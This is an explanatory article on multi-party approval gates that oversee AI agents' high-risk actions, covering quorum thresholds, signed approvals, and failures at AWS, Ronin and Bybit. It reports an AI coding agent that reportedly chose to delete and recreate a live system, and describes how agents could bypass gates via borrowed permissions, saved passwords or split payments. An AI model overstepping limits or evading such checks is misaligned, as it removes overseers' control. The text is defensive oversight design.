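False alarms matter too, especially in a large group. Suppose each person with a stop button notices a real danger half the time and presses the button needlessly on one day in a hundred. If three people have buttons and one press is enough, they stop 87.5% of dangers and halt the agent needlessly on 3% of days. Requiring two presses would stop only half of the dangers. With ten people, requiring one press stops 99.9% of dangers but halts the agent needlessly on 9.6% of days. Requiring two still stops 98.9% of dangers and reduces needless halts to 0.4% of days.

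A company could let one person pause an agent for an hour and require a second person to keep it stopped. Restarting it within the hour should need as many approvals as the original action, or whoever wanted the action could start it again. To prevent sabotage by repeated pauses, the company could limit each person to one pause per request.

Stopping also has to be safe. If an agent is halfway through moving a database, an immediate halt could leave records split between two systems, so the stop button should make the agent finish or reverse the current step first.

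### What should happen when approvers disagree?

When someone objects to a request, Amazon's gate still lets the request through if enough other people approve, while Snowflake's blocks it. A gate can also send disputed requests to someone else.

*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a rule with separate thresholds for approval and rejection. The gate rejects a request if anyone with a veto rejects it, or if the number of rejections reaches a set limit. It passes any other request that has at least k approvals and escalates the rest. Approvers can also abstain, which separates those who don't know from those who object.

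Their prototype has seven approvers of five kinds, including policy checkers, a simulator and a link to a human reviewer. Low-risk changes need three approvals from at least two kinds, and high-risk changes need four from at least three kinds. For protected systems, the human reviewer and the approvers that check what else depends on the system have vetoes. Giving vetoes only to approvers with particular knowledge blocks fewer actions that should happen than requiring unanimity does. In the backup example, the lawyer could have a veto over deletions while the other approvers have ordinary votes.

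Escalation can greatly reduce both kinds of error. Suppose all five approvers in the running example vote, and compare three ways of treating dissent:

| Treatment of dissent | Good actions blocked | Bad actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored if three approve | 0.12% | 5.8% |
| Any refusal blocks | 22.6% | 0.03% |
| Four approvals pass, three refusals block, and a sixth reviewer decides if the vote is 3–2 in favour | 0.22% | 1.7% |

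At κ = 1, the version with escalation has a loss of 0.019, compared with 0.029 for a plain 4-of-5 rule. The sixth reviewer is no more accurate than the others, but sees only about 2% of requests, or about four a day out of 200. The gain would be smaller if the sixth reviewer tended to make the same mistakes as the others, and a reviewer who always sides with the majority would turn the rule back into 3-of-5.

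He and Yu tested their system on 10,000 synthetic requests, of which 2,400 were unsafe. It blocked or escalated all 2,400, while a policy check alone let 336 through. This mainly shows that the software enforced its rules on cases designed to test them. A gate that escalated every request would also have stopped all 2,400. He and Yu don't report how many of the 7,600 legitimate requests their system blocked or escalated, so the test provides little evidence about false refusals.

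### Deadlines, deputies and emergency overrides

An approval deadline stops old requests from piling up, but it also rejects any request that nobody answers in time. If requests expire after 24 hours and nobody works at weekends, one made on Friday evening will fail however good it is. Automatically approving unanswered requests would be worse, because an attacker could submit one just before a holiday and wait. When the deadline passes, the gate could instead send the request to someone who is available.

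Approvals should expire too, since the facts can change after people vote. In He and Yu's prototype, permission to carry out a destructive action typically lasts five minutes. Before the agent shuts down a server, the software also rechecks that nobody is using it.

Another way to avoid deadlock is to lower the threshold over time. Ray and Saraswathi give the example of a company whose Bitcoin needs signatures from two of three executives. After a year, one signature is enough, and after five years, the chairman can sign alone. In their model, a falling threshold is best if both the owner and any attacker gradually lose access to keys. If the attacker gains access faster than the owner loses it, the threshold should rise instead.

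A falling threshold is riskier for an agent's requests, because an attacker can submit one and wait for the threshold to drop. With the percentages used earlier, an attacker has a 0.73% chance of satisfying a 2-of-3 rule, but a 14% chance if it drops to 1-of-3.

Deputies make approvals easier to get without lowering the threshold. If each of three required approvers has a deputy who is also available 90% of the time, a 3-of-3 rule can be met 97% of the time instead of 72.9%. But if an attacker can use either person's account, the chance that they control all three approvals rises from 0.01% to 0.09%. A 3-of-5 rule does about as well with five people instead of six, but three engineers could then approve a deletion without the lawyer, whereas the lawyer's deputy would be another lawyer. The gate must also count people, not roles, or someone who is deputy to two absent colleagues could approve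 a request twice.

Emergencies may leave no time to get approval even from deputies. An emergency override (often called "break-glass" access) lets staff act with fewer approvals than usual. A proposal by He and Yu would allow this, but the system must still limit the action to its exact target and record the evidence, and someone must review the action afterwards. Permission under their override typically lasts two minutes.

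An emergency override that is too easy to use can defeat the ordinary rule. If any one of five approvers can declare an emergency and approve the action alone, an attacker has a 23% chance of controlling enough accounts to use the override, even if the ordinary rule is 3-of-5. Requiring two emergency approvals cuts this to 2.3%. The agent shouldn't be able to declare an emergency, since a mistaken or manipulated agent may describe any request as urgent.

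The company can also limit the override to urgent actions that staff can reverse later, such as disconnecting a server. If staff need the override every week for ordinary work, the usual threshold is probably too high, or the company has too few approvers.

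## How is an approval rule enforced, and how have such rules failed?

An agent can bypass a 4-of-5 rule if it has a password that lets it delete files directly. To enforce the rule, a company must make sure that the storage system deletes nothing without the required approvals, and that each approval is genuine and applies to that particular deletion.

Schrock's *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (2026) proposes a detailed way to do this. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The draft comes from one company, EMILIA Protocol, and the IETF has not adopted it. The September 2026 version builds on the procedure for individual approvals in Schrock's *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (2026) and covers only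 human approvers, so a company with AI models on its panel would have to adapt it.

### From request to deletion

Suppose the agent asks to delete the four-year-old backups, and the company uses a 2-of-3 rule. The gate first records what the agent wants to do, to which files, and on which system. It puts the record into a standard form, so that the same details always produce the same text, and calculates a hash of that text. A hash is a short string that identifies the record, because nobody knows a practical way to write two records with the same hash. If the agent swaps in last month's backups after two people have approved, the hash no longer matches the one they approved, and their approvals don't count.

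This works only if the record is specific. If the recorded action is "delete everything in the archive folder" and someone moves new files into the folder before the deletion runs, the hash stays the same even though more files will be deleted. The record should list the files by name and preferably include a hash of each file's contents.

The gate then prepares a separate form for each approver, containing the action's hash, the approver's name, the version of the approval policy, an expiry time and a single-use random number. The approver's device displays the action, checks a fingerprint or PIN, and signs a hash of the form with a private key stored on the device. Only that key can produce the signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key.

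An attacker who takes over the gate therefore can't forge an approval. With an ordinary "approve" button, they could edit the gate's database to show that the lawyer had clicked it.

But an attacker who controls the directory of keys doesn't need to forge anything. The gate uses this directory to look up which key belongs to the lawyer, so the attacker can register their own key under the lawyer's name. Schrock therefore wants the company to control the directory with its own key. If the gate's operator runs the directory instead, someone else must sign each new entry.

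Finally, a separate component, the executor, checks the signatures and carries out the deletion. In the strongest arrangement, the executor is the storage system itself, so nobody can get around the check without controlling that system. In a weaker one, software between the agent and the storage system checks the signatures. This protects against the agent's mistakes and prompt injection, but not against someone who can change the software. In the weakest, the agent acts freely and the signatures only give auditors a record. According to Schrock, vendors often claim a stronger arrangement than the customer has installed.

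The executor must also record each approval it has used. Otherwise, the agent could present the same two signatures twice, which is harmless if the action is deleting a file but not if it is paying a supplier. If the company runs two copies of its payment system, they need to share this record, or each could accept the same approval once.

### Which signatures count

EP-QUORUM's executor accepts a set of approvals only if it passes every check. The main ones are:

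| Check | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Every signature is valid | Someone forges the lawyer's approval |
| Everyone signed the same action | The gate counts an approval of one deletion towards another |
| Each approver is on the list for this action, in the listed role | An engineer approves in the lawyer's place |
| The approvers are different people, and none of them made the request | One person approves twice, or approves their own request |
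| Their keys are all different | Someone registers one device under two names |
| There are at least k approvals | The action runs with only some of the approvals it needs |
| All the approvals fall within a set time of the first | An attacker completes an old request that already has some approvals |

The executor has to get the approval policy from a trusted source, not from the package that contains the signatures. If it accepted a policy sent with the request, an attacker could attach one that required a single approval. Each signature also covers a hash of the policy, so an approval given under a 3-of-5 rule doesn't count if the company later switches to 1-of-5.

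The executor refuses an action if a check fails or if it meets something it doesn't recognise. This can block good actions too, for example when one invalid signature makes the whole set fail even though enough of the others are valid. The gate therefore checks each signature when it arrives and leaves out any that fail, so that one faulty phone can't block a request. The executor then repeats all the checks, because an attacker may control the gate.

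The time limit is 15 minutes by default, far shorter than the 24 hours that AWS allows, so an attacker who obtains one approval has little time to take over a second approver. But two people who each signed at a random moment in an eight-hour day would have only about a 6% chance of signing within 15 minutes of each other. The company could let them read the request at any time and then sign at an agreed time. The check also relies on times written in the forms, which a compromised gate could backdate, so the executor needs its own clock to enforce expiry.

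*counter-sign* (Kumaresan, 2026), a similar draft from another company, is stricter about objections. One rejection permanently ends the request, however many people have approved it. When an action needs more than one approval, silence can never count as consent, and a request that times out leaves a signed record of the timeout.

In Kumaresan's design, the agent specifies in its own signed request how many approvals the request needs. An agent under an attacker's control could specify one approval instead of two. An executor using this design should compare that number with the company's own policy before counting any signatures.

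Neither draft is mature. Before September, EP-QUORUM had a design error in an optional feature that requires people to approve in a set order, such as the engineer before the lawyer. Each form included a hash of the previous approver's form, which was supposed to show that the previous approver had signed first. But someone could prepare all the forms in advance, collect the signatures in reverse order and present them as if they were in the right order. The new version uses a hash of the previous approver's completed signature, which doesn't exist until that person has signed.

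Schrock does not claim a formal proof of the corrected design. Three programs written in different languages give the same verdicts on a shared set of test cases, but one team wrote all three, so they could share a mistake, just as AI approvers built on the same model could.

### What two valid signatures don't show

Two valid signatures show that someone used two registered keys to approve a particular action, but not that the signers were honest. Schrock accepts that a quorum can collude, that someone could coerce all its members at once, and that one person could control several registered identities. The draft forbids anyone who implements it from calling a quorum collusion-proof. The signatures do provide a record of who approved the action, which may deter some people and helps auditors.

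The signatures also can't prove that anyone understood the request, or even read it. As partial evidence, Schrock suggests recording when the gate sent each form, when the approver first opened it and when they signed. If the lawyer opens a list of 400 files and signs four seconds later, the executor or an auditor can give that approval less weight. But an approver can leave the form open without reading it, and the gate that records the times may falsify them. Because of approval fatigue, Schrock would reserve quorums for rare actions with serious consequences.

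Schrock's draft suggests showing each approver in a high-value, ordered procedure what the earlier ones decided, because a dishonest gate could show the engineer and the lawyer different forms. But in the experiments on inspection, inspectors who could see a colleague's marks spent less time searching. A company could probably avoid this problem by having the executor compare the forms automatically and alert the approvers to any difference, without showing them each other's votes.

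### Why splitting a key isn't the same as approval

A company might instead lock the deletion function with a secret key and use Shamir's method to split the key into three pieces, one each for the engineer, the lawyer and the head of infrastructure. If any two pieces can recover the key, this looks like a 2-of-3 rule.

Recovering the key shows only that someone combined two pieces. The engineer may have copied the lawyer's piece, or both pieces may be on servers that release them whenever a program requests them. Schrock's draft therefore forbids describing a split key as a form of EP-QUORUM approval unless each holder also signs an approval of the action.

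A recovered key also works for deletions other than the one approved. If the engineer and the lawyer combine their pieces to delete the old backups, whoever then has the key can delete last month's too, until the company changes the key.

Threshold signatures solve this second problem. The holders' devices jointly sign one specific request without assembling the key in one place. But the result often looks like an ordinary signature, so it doesn't show which holders took part. A device can also contribute its share without its owner reading the request.

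Splitting a key still protects it against theft and loss, so a company may want to use both methods. Each holder's device could contribute its share only after checking that the holder had signed an approval of the same request. A thief who stole two shares could still misuse the key, but two uncompromised devices wouldn't help delete anything their owners hadn't approved.

### When the agent can go around the gate

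In December 2025, an outage at AWS affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. The Financial Times later reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change the live system. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The agent had the same permissions as the engineer, and the change didn't need a second person's approval, although such changes normally do.

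Amazon disputed this account in a public statement, blaming the outage on a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and saying the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It described the event as brief and limited to one service in one region. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment.

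A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times about at least two outages involving AI tools, but Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false. After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

The accounts differ over whether to blame the AI, but in both, one engineer's permissions were enough to change a live system. If a second person was normally required to approve such changes, the system didn't enforce that rule. A person with those permissions could have bypassed the rule by accident, and the agent could bypass it too because it had been given the same permissions.

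Kiro's default request for authorisation wouldn't have fixed this, because it goes to the engineer using the tool. Even a careful engineer supplies only one approval, for work they started themselves. A company that wants a second approval should give the agent its own account and let only the executor delete anything important. The engineer's everyday account shouldn't have that permission either, because the agent may find a saved password for the account and use it.

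After several outages on its shopping site in March 2026, Amazon also began requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. One of the outages blocked checkout for six hours. Amazon said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools and that faulty AI-written code was not the root cause, Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports.

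An approval rule for AI-assisted changes could be hard to enforce if it depends on engineers saying when they used AI. Many developers already skip checks they have reason to make. In a survey of 1,100 developers described by TechTarget, 96% didn't trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. The company behind the survey sells code-checking software, so it has an interest in the result. Requiring approval for every change to a live system would be easier to enforce, because the system could reject any unapproved change, whether or not AI was used.

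### When one organisation controls most of the keys

In 2022, thieves stole about $600 million in cryptocurrency from Ronin, a network built for the online game Axie Infinity. They took it from a bridge, a system for moving money between Ronin and another network. Nine computers, called validators, each had a key, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five of them.

Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine. The owner of a fifth had let Sky Mavis use its signature to help with heavy traffic, and nobody cancelled the permission afterwards. The thieves could therefore get all five signatures by breaking into Sky Mavis's systems. Nobody noticed the theft for six days.

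Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking into any one organisation. If nine independent organisations had each held one key, the attacker would have had about a 0.003% chance of getting at least five. Because one company had access to five keys, the chance was at least 5%, about 1,500 times as high.

EP-QUORUM's checks might not have prevented this. The thieves had valid signatures from five different keys, and a directory could have listed those keys under five names. Checking signatures can't reveal that one company has access to all five keys, so the people who register the keys have to find that out.

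Raising the threshold to eight would have forced the thieves to get three of the four remaining keys, but any two absent validators could then have stopped all withdrawals. A limit on each organisation's votes would have been less disruptive. If the bridge had counted at most two of Sky Mavis's own signatures, the thieves would have needed two more keys even with the borrowed one. An expiry date on the borrowed permission would also have helped.

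A company's approval panel can have the same weakness without anyone intending it. The engineer, the lawyer and the head of infrastructure may have separate accounts and keys. But if one IT administrator can reset all three accounts and register new devices for them, anyone who takes over the administrator's account can approve whatever they like. Someone other than the administrator should therefore have to approve each new device, and perhaps a day should pass before it can be used to approve anything serious.

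### When approvers see the wrong action

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from a wallet at the exchange Bybit. The wallet needed signatures from several people, and the thieves had tampered with the web page that the signers used to review transactions. The page showed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the signers' devices received an instruction that would give the thieves control of the wallet. The devices displayed this instruction in a form that people couldn't easily understand, and the signers approved it.

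Enough people had signed the same action, each with a different key, so an executor that checked only these things would have accepted the instruction. Nobody had to forge a signature or bribe a signer. More signers would have helped little if they had relied on the same page, which would probably have misled them too.

Schrock calls this kind of attack the gravest risk in the design, because a signature can't prove what was on the approver's screen. The first of three proposed defences is for the approver's device to generate its display from the same data it hashes, never from a separate description. For high-value actions, the policy should also fix the display template, so that each approver's signature covers the template as well as the action.

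For the most serious actions, a second display, run by a different operator, should show the most important details. In the backup case, the storage system could send the file names and dates straight to each approver's phone. An attacker would then have to tamper with both displays to deceive approvers who compare them, though approvers may not always do so. If three people must all approve and each independently compares the displays half the time, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one notices a difference.

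An AI agent's approvers can see a misleading description even without an attack. An agent that has misunderstood the company's retention rules might sincerely describe its request as "removing expired duplicates", and an uncompromised gate would show that mistake to every approver. The gate should produce its own description from the command and show the agent's explanation separately, clearly labelled.

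Approvers can see an accurate request and still not know what it would do. If the agent asks to run a script called "cleanup", the name doesn't show what the script does, and someone could change its contents after they approve it. The gate should include the contents in the hash and show approvers what the script would delete. At Bybit, the signers' devices received the real instruction, but the signers couldn't read it.

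Another defence is to have the executor block some actions no matter who approves them. A wallet could reject any change of control that arrives through the process for ordinary transfers, and a storage system could block the deletion of files that a court has ordered the company to keep. These limits are especially useful against requests that would fool every approver, because they don't depend on anyone noticing the problem.

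### Testing the gate

A company can look for these weaknesses before an attacker finds them. A tester can try to delete a test file without approval, using the agent's account and every password the agent can reach. The tester should also try to change the file-protection settings and the list of approvers, since an agent that can change those may not need to defeat the gate itself.

To find out who controls the approvals, the company should list everyone who can use, reset or replace each approver's key, including outside suppliers. If one administrator can do any of these for k approvers, the k-of-n rule doesn't protect the company from that administrator, however large k is.

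Schrock suggests testing whether approvers notice a false display by running drills they have agreed to in advance. The gate could show a deletion of old backups on one screen and a different set of files on another, with the executor set to refuse the request whatever happens. If the approvers sign anyway, the second display isn't yet providing much protection.

The company should repeat the first two tests whenever it changes permissions or adds an approver. Ronin's borrowed signature had a sensible purpose when its owner first allowed it, and a test then might have found nothing wrong. The permission became dangerous because nobody revoked it once it was no longer needed.

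## What approval rules would suit an organisation running AI agents?

A gate can enforce only the rules a company writes for it. Published guidance can help a company decide which actions need approval, but it rarely specifies how many approvers they need.

### What published rules require

AWS's advice for people who build agents, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, sorts actions into three tiers. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions by itself. It also goes ahead with medium-risk actions, but an operator knows about them. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's approval. If that person doesn't answer in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or falls back to a safe default.

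AWS doesn't give a number of approvers for the top tier, although its multi-party approval product requires at least two approvals. The top tier also covers every irreversible action, however small, so an agent would need approval to send a meeting reminder. A company that adopts these tiers could exempt irreversible actions that can't do much harm.

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum number of approvals for AI systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera to a database. An organisation can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it (European Commission, *Article 14*, paragraph 5). The requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

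Lawmakers wanted extra oversight because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person concerned, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*. That reason doesn't explain why they chose two people instead of three. The person operating the system can be one of the two.

Two people looking at the same blurred image could easily make the same mistake, so the second check may add less than it seems. The exemption also fits poorly with the reason for the rule, since a false match by the police can lead to an arrest.

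The requirement doesn't apply yet. The EU postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

Guidance specific to agents is less precise. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five cybersecurity agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They recommend approval by multiple agents for actions with moderate stakes, and approval by a person as well when the stakes are high. They don't specify how many agents are needed, or whether copies of one model, which make nearly all the same mistakes, would count as separate approvers.

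The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An organisation that followed this advice would have few high-stakes requests to approve.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work. If nobody can be reached to approve an action, the system should refuse it. The framework also gives no general number of approvals.

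One of IMDA's case studies implies a threshold of one approval. Dayos, a company that automates office work, scored each type of IT support request by the severity of a mistake, its reversibility, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need a qualified engineer's approval. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. One approval may well be enough for the 30%, but the case study doesn't explain why Dayos chose that number.

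The AI Act is therefore the only one of these four that requires more than one human approval. None of the four justifies the number of approvals it requires by comparing error rates and costs.

### How many reviews would an organisation need?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often agents take irreversible actions. Its researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message, from customers using Anthropic's models. Claude, the company's AI model, classified 0.8% of them as irreversible.

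At that rate, an agent takes eight irreversible actions in every 1,000. If each of those needs three approvals and other actions need none, approvers do 24 reviews. Requiring one approval for every action would take 1,000 reviews, and requiring three would take 3,000.

At 24 reviews per 1,000 actions, the agent that makes 200 requests a day would need about five reviews a day, or 24 minutes of reading at five minutes each. Requiring one approval for every request would take almost 17 hours. But a company with 100 such agents would still need 40 hours of reading a day, which is full-time work for five people.

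The 0.8% figure has several weaknesses:

- The sample covers one AI provider, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where many changes are easy to undo.
- The researchers sampled calls, not jobs, so agents that edit files hundreds of times count for more than agents that finish in a few steps.
- Claude classified the calls, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand.
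- Some calls came from tests, so their effects may not have been real.
- Claude saw each call in isolation, so it could have missed a series of harmless calls that did lasting damage together.

An agent that mainly emails customers would have a much higher share of irreversible actions. If 4% of its actions were irreversible and each of those needed three approvals, there would be 120 reviews per 1,000 actions, still far fewer than the 1,000 needed to review every action once.

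Anthropic argues that laws shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest because it sells agents, but the amount of work needed to review every action supports its argument.

It also found that experienced users of its coding agent let it run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Interrupting works for a long job that is going wrong, but it wouldn't have helped PocketOS, whose database disappeared in nine seconds.

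### How many approvals for a $200,000 transfer?

Suppose an agent asks to pay a supplier $200,000, and the company can't get the money back if the payment is wrong. One such request in 100 is bad, each review costs $25, and each approver passes 20% of bad requests. Every approver must agree. Leaving out the cost of blocking good transfers for now, the expected cost per request is:

| Approvals | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 | Correlation of 0.6, with 90% of bad transfers recovered |
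|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $200 |
| 1 | $425 | $425 | $65 |
| 2 | $130 | $248 | $70 |
| 3 | $91 | $203 | $88 |
| 4 | $103 | $192 | $109 |
| 5 | $126 | $197 | $132 |

If the approvers err independently, three approvals are best, because a fourth would cost $25 and prevent only about $13 of losses. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the fourth is worth the $25, because three approvers still let through 6.4% of bad transfers.

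The company then pays for more reviews and gets less protection. Before counting the cost of reviews, the expected loss per transfer is about $92 with four correlated approvers, compared with about $3 if the four were independent.

The fourth approval saves only about $11 overall, so the case for it is weak. If each approver wrongly refuses 5% of good transfers, four correlated approvers block about 13% of them, compared with 11% for three. Three approvals are cheaper than four once a blocked transfer costs more than about $500 in late fees and repeated work.

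The last column shows what happens if the company can recall a transfer for a day and recovers 90% of the bad ones. With this recall window and no approvers, each request costs $200, about the same as with four approvers and no window. A single approval is cheapest with the window, at $65 per request, which is $127 less than the best panel without a window. If the window works by holding the money back for a day, the delay costs the supplier about $27 in interest at 5% a year.

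However, someone has to notice the bad transfer before the window closes. A person who didn't approve the payment could call the supplier, using a number already on file, to confirm the account details. If this person instead relies on the same forged invoice as the approvers, the company may recover far fewer of the transfers that got past them. At a 50% recovery rate, three approvals would be best again, at about $139.

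### An illustrative set of rules

The table below applies the same reasoning to five actions, assuming that 1% of requests are bad and that the approvers' errors have a correlation of 0.6. Each request goes to k people or systems, and to a deputy only when one of them doesn't answer. A single refusal blocks the request.

| Action | k | n | Approvers | Waiting period | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
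| Read a record | 0 | 0 | None | None | The record's owner |
| Edit a draft | 0 | 0 | None | None | Anyone working on the draft |
| Refund $50 | 1 | 2 | An AI model, with a person as deputy | None | Any support worker |
| Transfer $200,000 | 2 | 4 | One person from finance and one from purchasing, each with a deputy | One day, with recall | Anyone in finance or purchasing |
| Delete all backups of a retired system | 3 | 6 | A database engineer, a lawyer and the head of infrastructure, each with a deputy | 30 days, with the backups locked but recoverable | Any employee |

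Reading a record changes nothing, so the agent needs permission to open it but not approval for each read. If the record is private and the agent can also send messages or browse the web, the outgoing message should need an approval, because that is the step that would leak the data.

An agent can edit a draft without approval as long as the system keeps earlier versions. If it doesn't, the company should turn on version history before it considers adding an approver. An edit that goes live as soon as the agent saves it, such as a change to a page on the company's website, should follow the rule for publishing.

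For the refund, the expected loss without any check is 50 cents. A $25 human review would save 40 cents of that. Even if half of all refund requests were bad, a human review would cost more than it saved. An AI check is worthwhile if it costs less than 40 cents, including the cost of any good refunds it blocks. The entry therefore hardly depends on how common bad refunds are, but it does depend on whether they are linked.

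The transfer requires two approvals. The second costs about $5 more than it is expected to save, but it prevents anyone with a single stolen account from sending the money. The purchasing manager knows whether the goods arrived and the finance manager can check the account details, so they are also less likely to make the same mistake than two people from finance. The company should require three or four approvals if there is no recall window, or even with the window if 10% of requests are bad, as they might be during an attack on the agent.

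The backups need a separate calculation. Suppose wrongly deleting them would cost $10 million, and refusing a harmless deletion wastes $1,000 on storage. If the 30-day lock lets the company recover from 99% of mistakes, three approvals cost about $250 per request, counting reviews, blocked deletions and remaining losses. Two would cost about $230, but three let the company require approval from the lawyer, the engineer and the head of infrastructure. If the lock recovers from only 90% of mistakes, three approvals cost about $820 per request, not much better than the $990 cost of refusing every request.

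Deputies let the company keep its required roles when someone is away, so the purchasing manager's deputy should also come from purchasing.

In every row, one person can stop the action because, for these five actions, a mistaken stop mostly causes delay. Any employee can stop the backup deletion because the company can't predict who still uses the backups. The person who stops it should have to give a reason, and the approvers can then decide whether to continue.

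The table doesn't fully follow the six agencies' advice, which calls for approval by several AI agents as well as a person when the stakes are high. Adding AI checks before people vote would take little effort, and one check could compare the supplier's bank details with those used for earlier payments.

### Small actions that add up

An agent could get around the rule for large transfers by paying the same supplier $2,000 a hundred times. It could do this without intending to evade the rule. It might have learned that small payments go through faster, or be following instructions that an attacker planted.

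A company can use the cost of a review to decide when small actions need a person's attention. If 1% of requests are bad and an approver catches 80% of them, a $25 review pays for itself once the possible loss exceeds $3,125, or about 62 refunds of $50. If the agent wrongly tries to refund $50 to every customer with a late parcel, all 62 refunds come from the same mistake, which a person can catch by reviewing them as one decision.

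The refund rule should therefore have a cumulative limit of around $3,000, after which a person reviews the refunds together. The reviewer should see the total and the agent's stated reason for the whole group, not only the refund that reached the limit.

The gate should apply one spending limit to all agents working on the same task or paying the same recipient. If each agent has its own limit, ten agents can spend ten times as much, and an agent that creates helpers may be able to get a new limit for each one. The gate should count spending over the previous 24 hours, because a daily limit that resets at midnight lets an agent spend twice that limit within a few minutes. It also needs a monthly limit, because $3,000 a day adds up to $90,000 in 30 days.

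IMDA describes a limit of this kind at Terminal 3, a data privacy company that uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each month's run, the human resources director sets the agent's authority, including which records it can use and a ceiling on the total bank transfer, equal to the total base salary plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms, so a series of small errors can't push the transfer over the ceiling, though errors within the margin can still get through.

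Approval rules should also depend on measures other than money. For backups, the measure should be how many usable copies would remain. Deleting one of five copies may need no approval, but deleting the last one should fall under the strictest rule even if the file is small. For customer records, the number of approvals could depend on how many different people's data the agent has read.

Some linked actions have no obvious total. If an agent changes a supplier's bank details, the change moves no money, but the next $200,000 payment goes to the new account. The company should therefore require the same two approvals for the change as for the largest payment that the change could redirect. Similarly, shortening how long the system keeps deleted files should need as many approvals as deleting the files themselves.

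Approving a whole plan is another way to keep linked actions together. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a version in Claude Code that also lets the user edit the plan before the agent begins. But a plan to "refund affected customers" could cover ten people or 10,000. The approved plan should state who will receive refunds and the maximum total, and the gate should stop the agent if it goes beyond either.

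Cumulative limits also block legitimate work. After a product recall, a company may need to refund thousands of people in a day. Before the refunds start, the company can raise the limit for that product to a stated total until a stated date, with the same approvals that a single payment of that total would need.

### Actions no quorum should be able to approve

Refusing a request is sometimes cheaper than relying on any realistic panel of approvers. If the company can't lock the backups before erasing them, requiring three unanimous approvals leaves an expected loss of about $6,400 per request, and requiring five leaves about $3,600. Refusing every request costs $990. The company should therefore forbid agents from immediately erasing backups, however many people approve.

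Agents also shouldn't be able to change the rules that restrain them. The Australian Signals Directorate and the other agencies say that organisations should prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. A company should also prohibit them from changing the list of approvers, the number of approvals required or the cumulative limits, because an agent that got one such change approved might never need another approval.

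The agencies are less strict about deleting logs, which they would allow once a person has reviewed and approved the request. A ban on agents deleting recent logs seems better, since the company needs those logs to find out whether the agent or an approver did something wrong. Old logs can expire on a schedule that the agent doesn't control.

People can still do work that the agent is banned from doing. At Dayos, the agent can't change permissions, but engineers can and do. If a court orders a company to destroy data permanently, its staff can follow a separate procedure with its own checks. The agent can help by listing the files, as long as it can't start the deletion.

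The company also has to protect the list of bans. If the two managers who approve transfers can also remove bans, they can lift a ban and then approve the action it prohibited. Removing a ban should require approval from people outside the usual panel and a waiting period of perhaps a week. Adding one can be much easier, because a mistaken ban usually does less harm than a missing one.

The bans should stay few and specific. A storage system can check whether an action would erase the last usable copy of a customer database, but a ban on "dangerous actions" would leave the agent or the gate to decide what counts as dangerous.

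### Revising the rules

The figures behind the table are guesses until the company has its own records. Refused requests are a good place to start. For each one, someone who didn't vote on it should find out whether the action really was bad.

Suppose an approver has reviewed 1,000 transfer requests and refused 40, of which ten turned out to be bad. Tests with planted bad requests show that the approver catches 80% of them. The 1,000 requests therefore probably included 12 or 13 bad ones, or about 1.25%, and the approver wrongly refused about 3% of the good ones. With only ten confirmed cases, the share of bad requests could be from about 0.6% to 2.3%. Across that range, one or two approvals are cheapest for a transfer with a recall window, so the company could keep the table's entry unchanged.

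IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may only mean that most requests are good, so the company should compare it with the results of planted tests. A very short response time is stronger evidence of careless review, especially when the request includes a long contract.

If planted tests showed that each approver approved half the bad transfers, the formula would require six independent approvals for a transfer with no recall window. A company would do better to find out why approvers miss these transfers. Perhaps the form shows the supplier's name but not that the account number is new. Fixing the form could cost less than a few days of extra reviews.

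A clean record is weak evidence for relaxing a rule. If 1% of requests are bad, a company that checked nothing would have a 37% chance of making 100 transfers with no bad ones. Even after 300 transfers without a loss, the true rate of bad transfers getting through could be as high as about 1%. The company should also use planted tests, and try a looser rule on small transfers before large ones.

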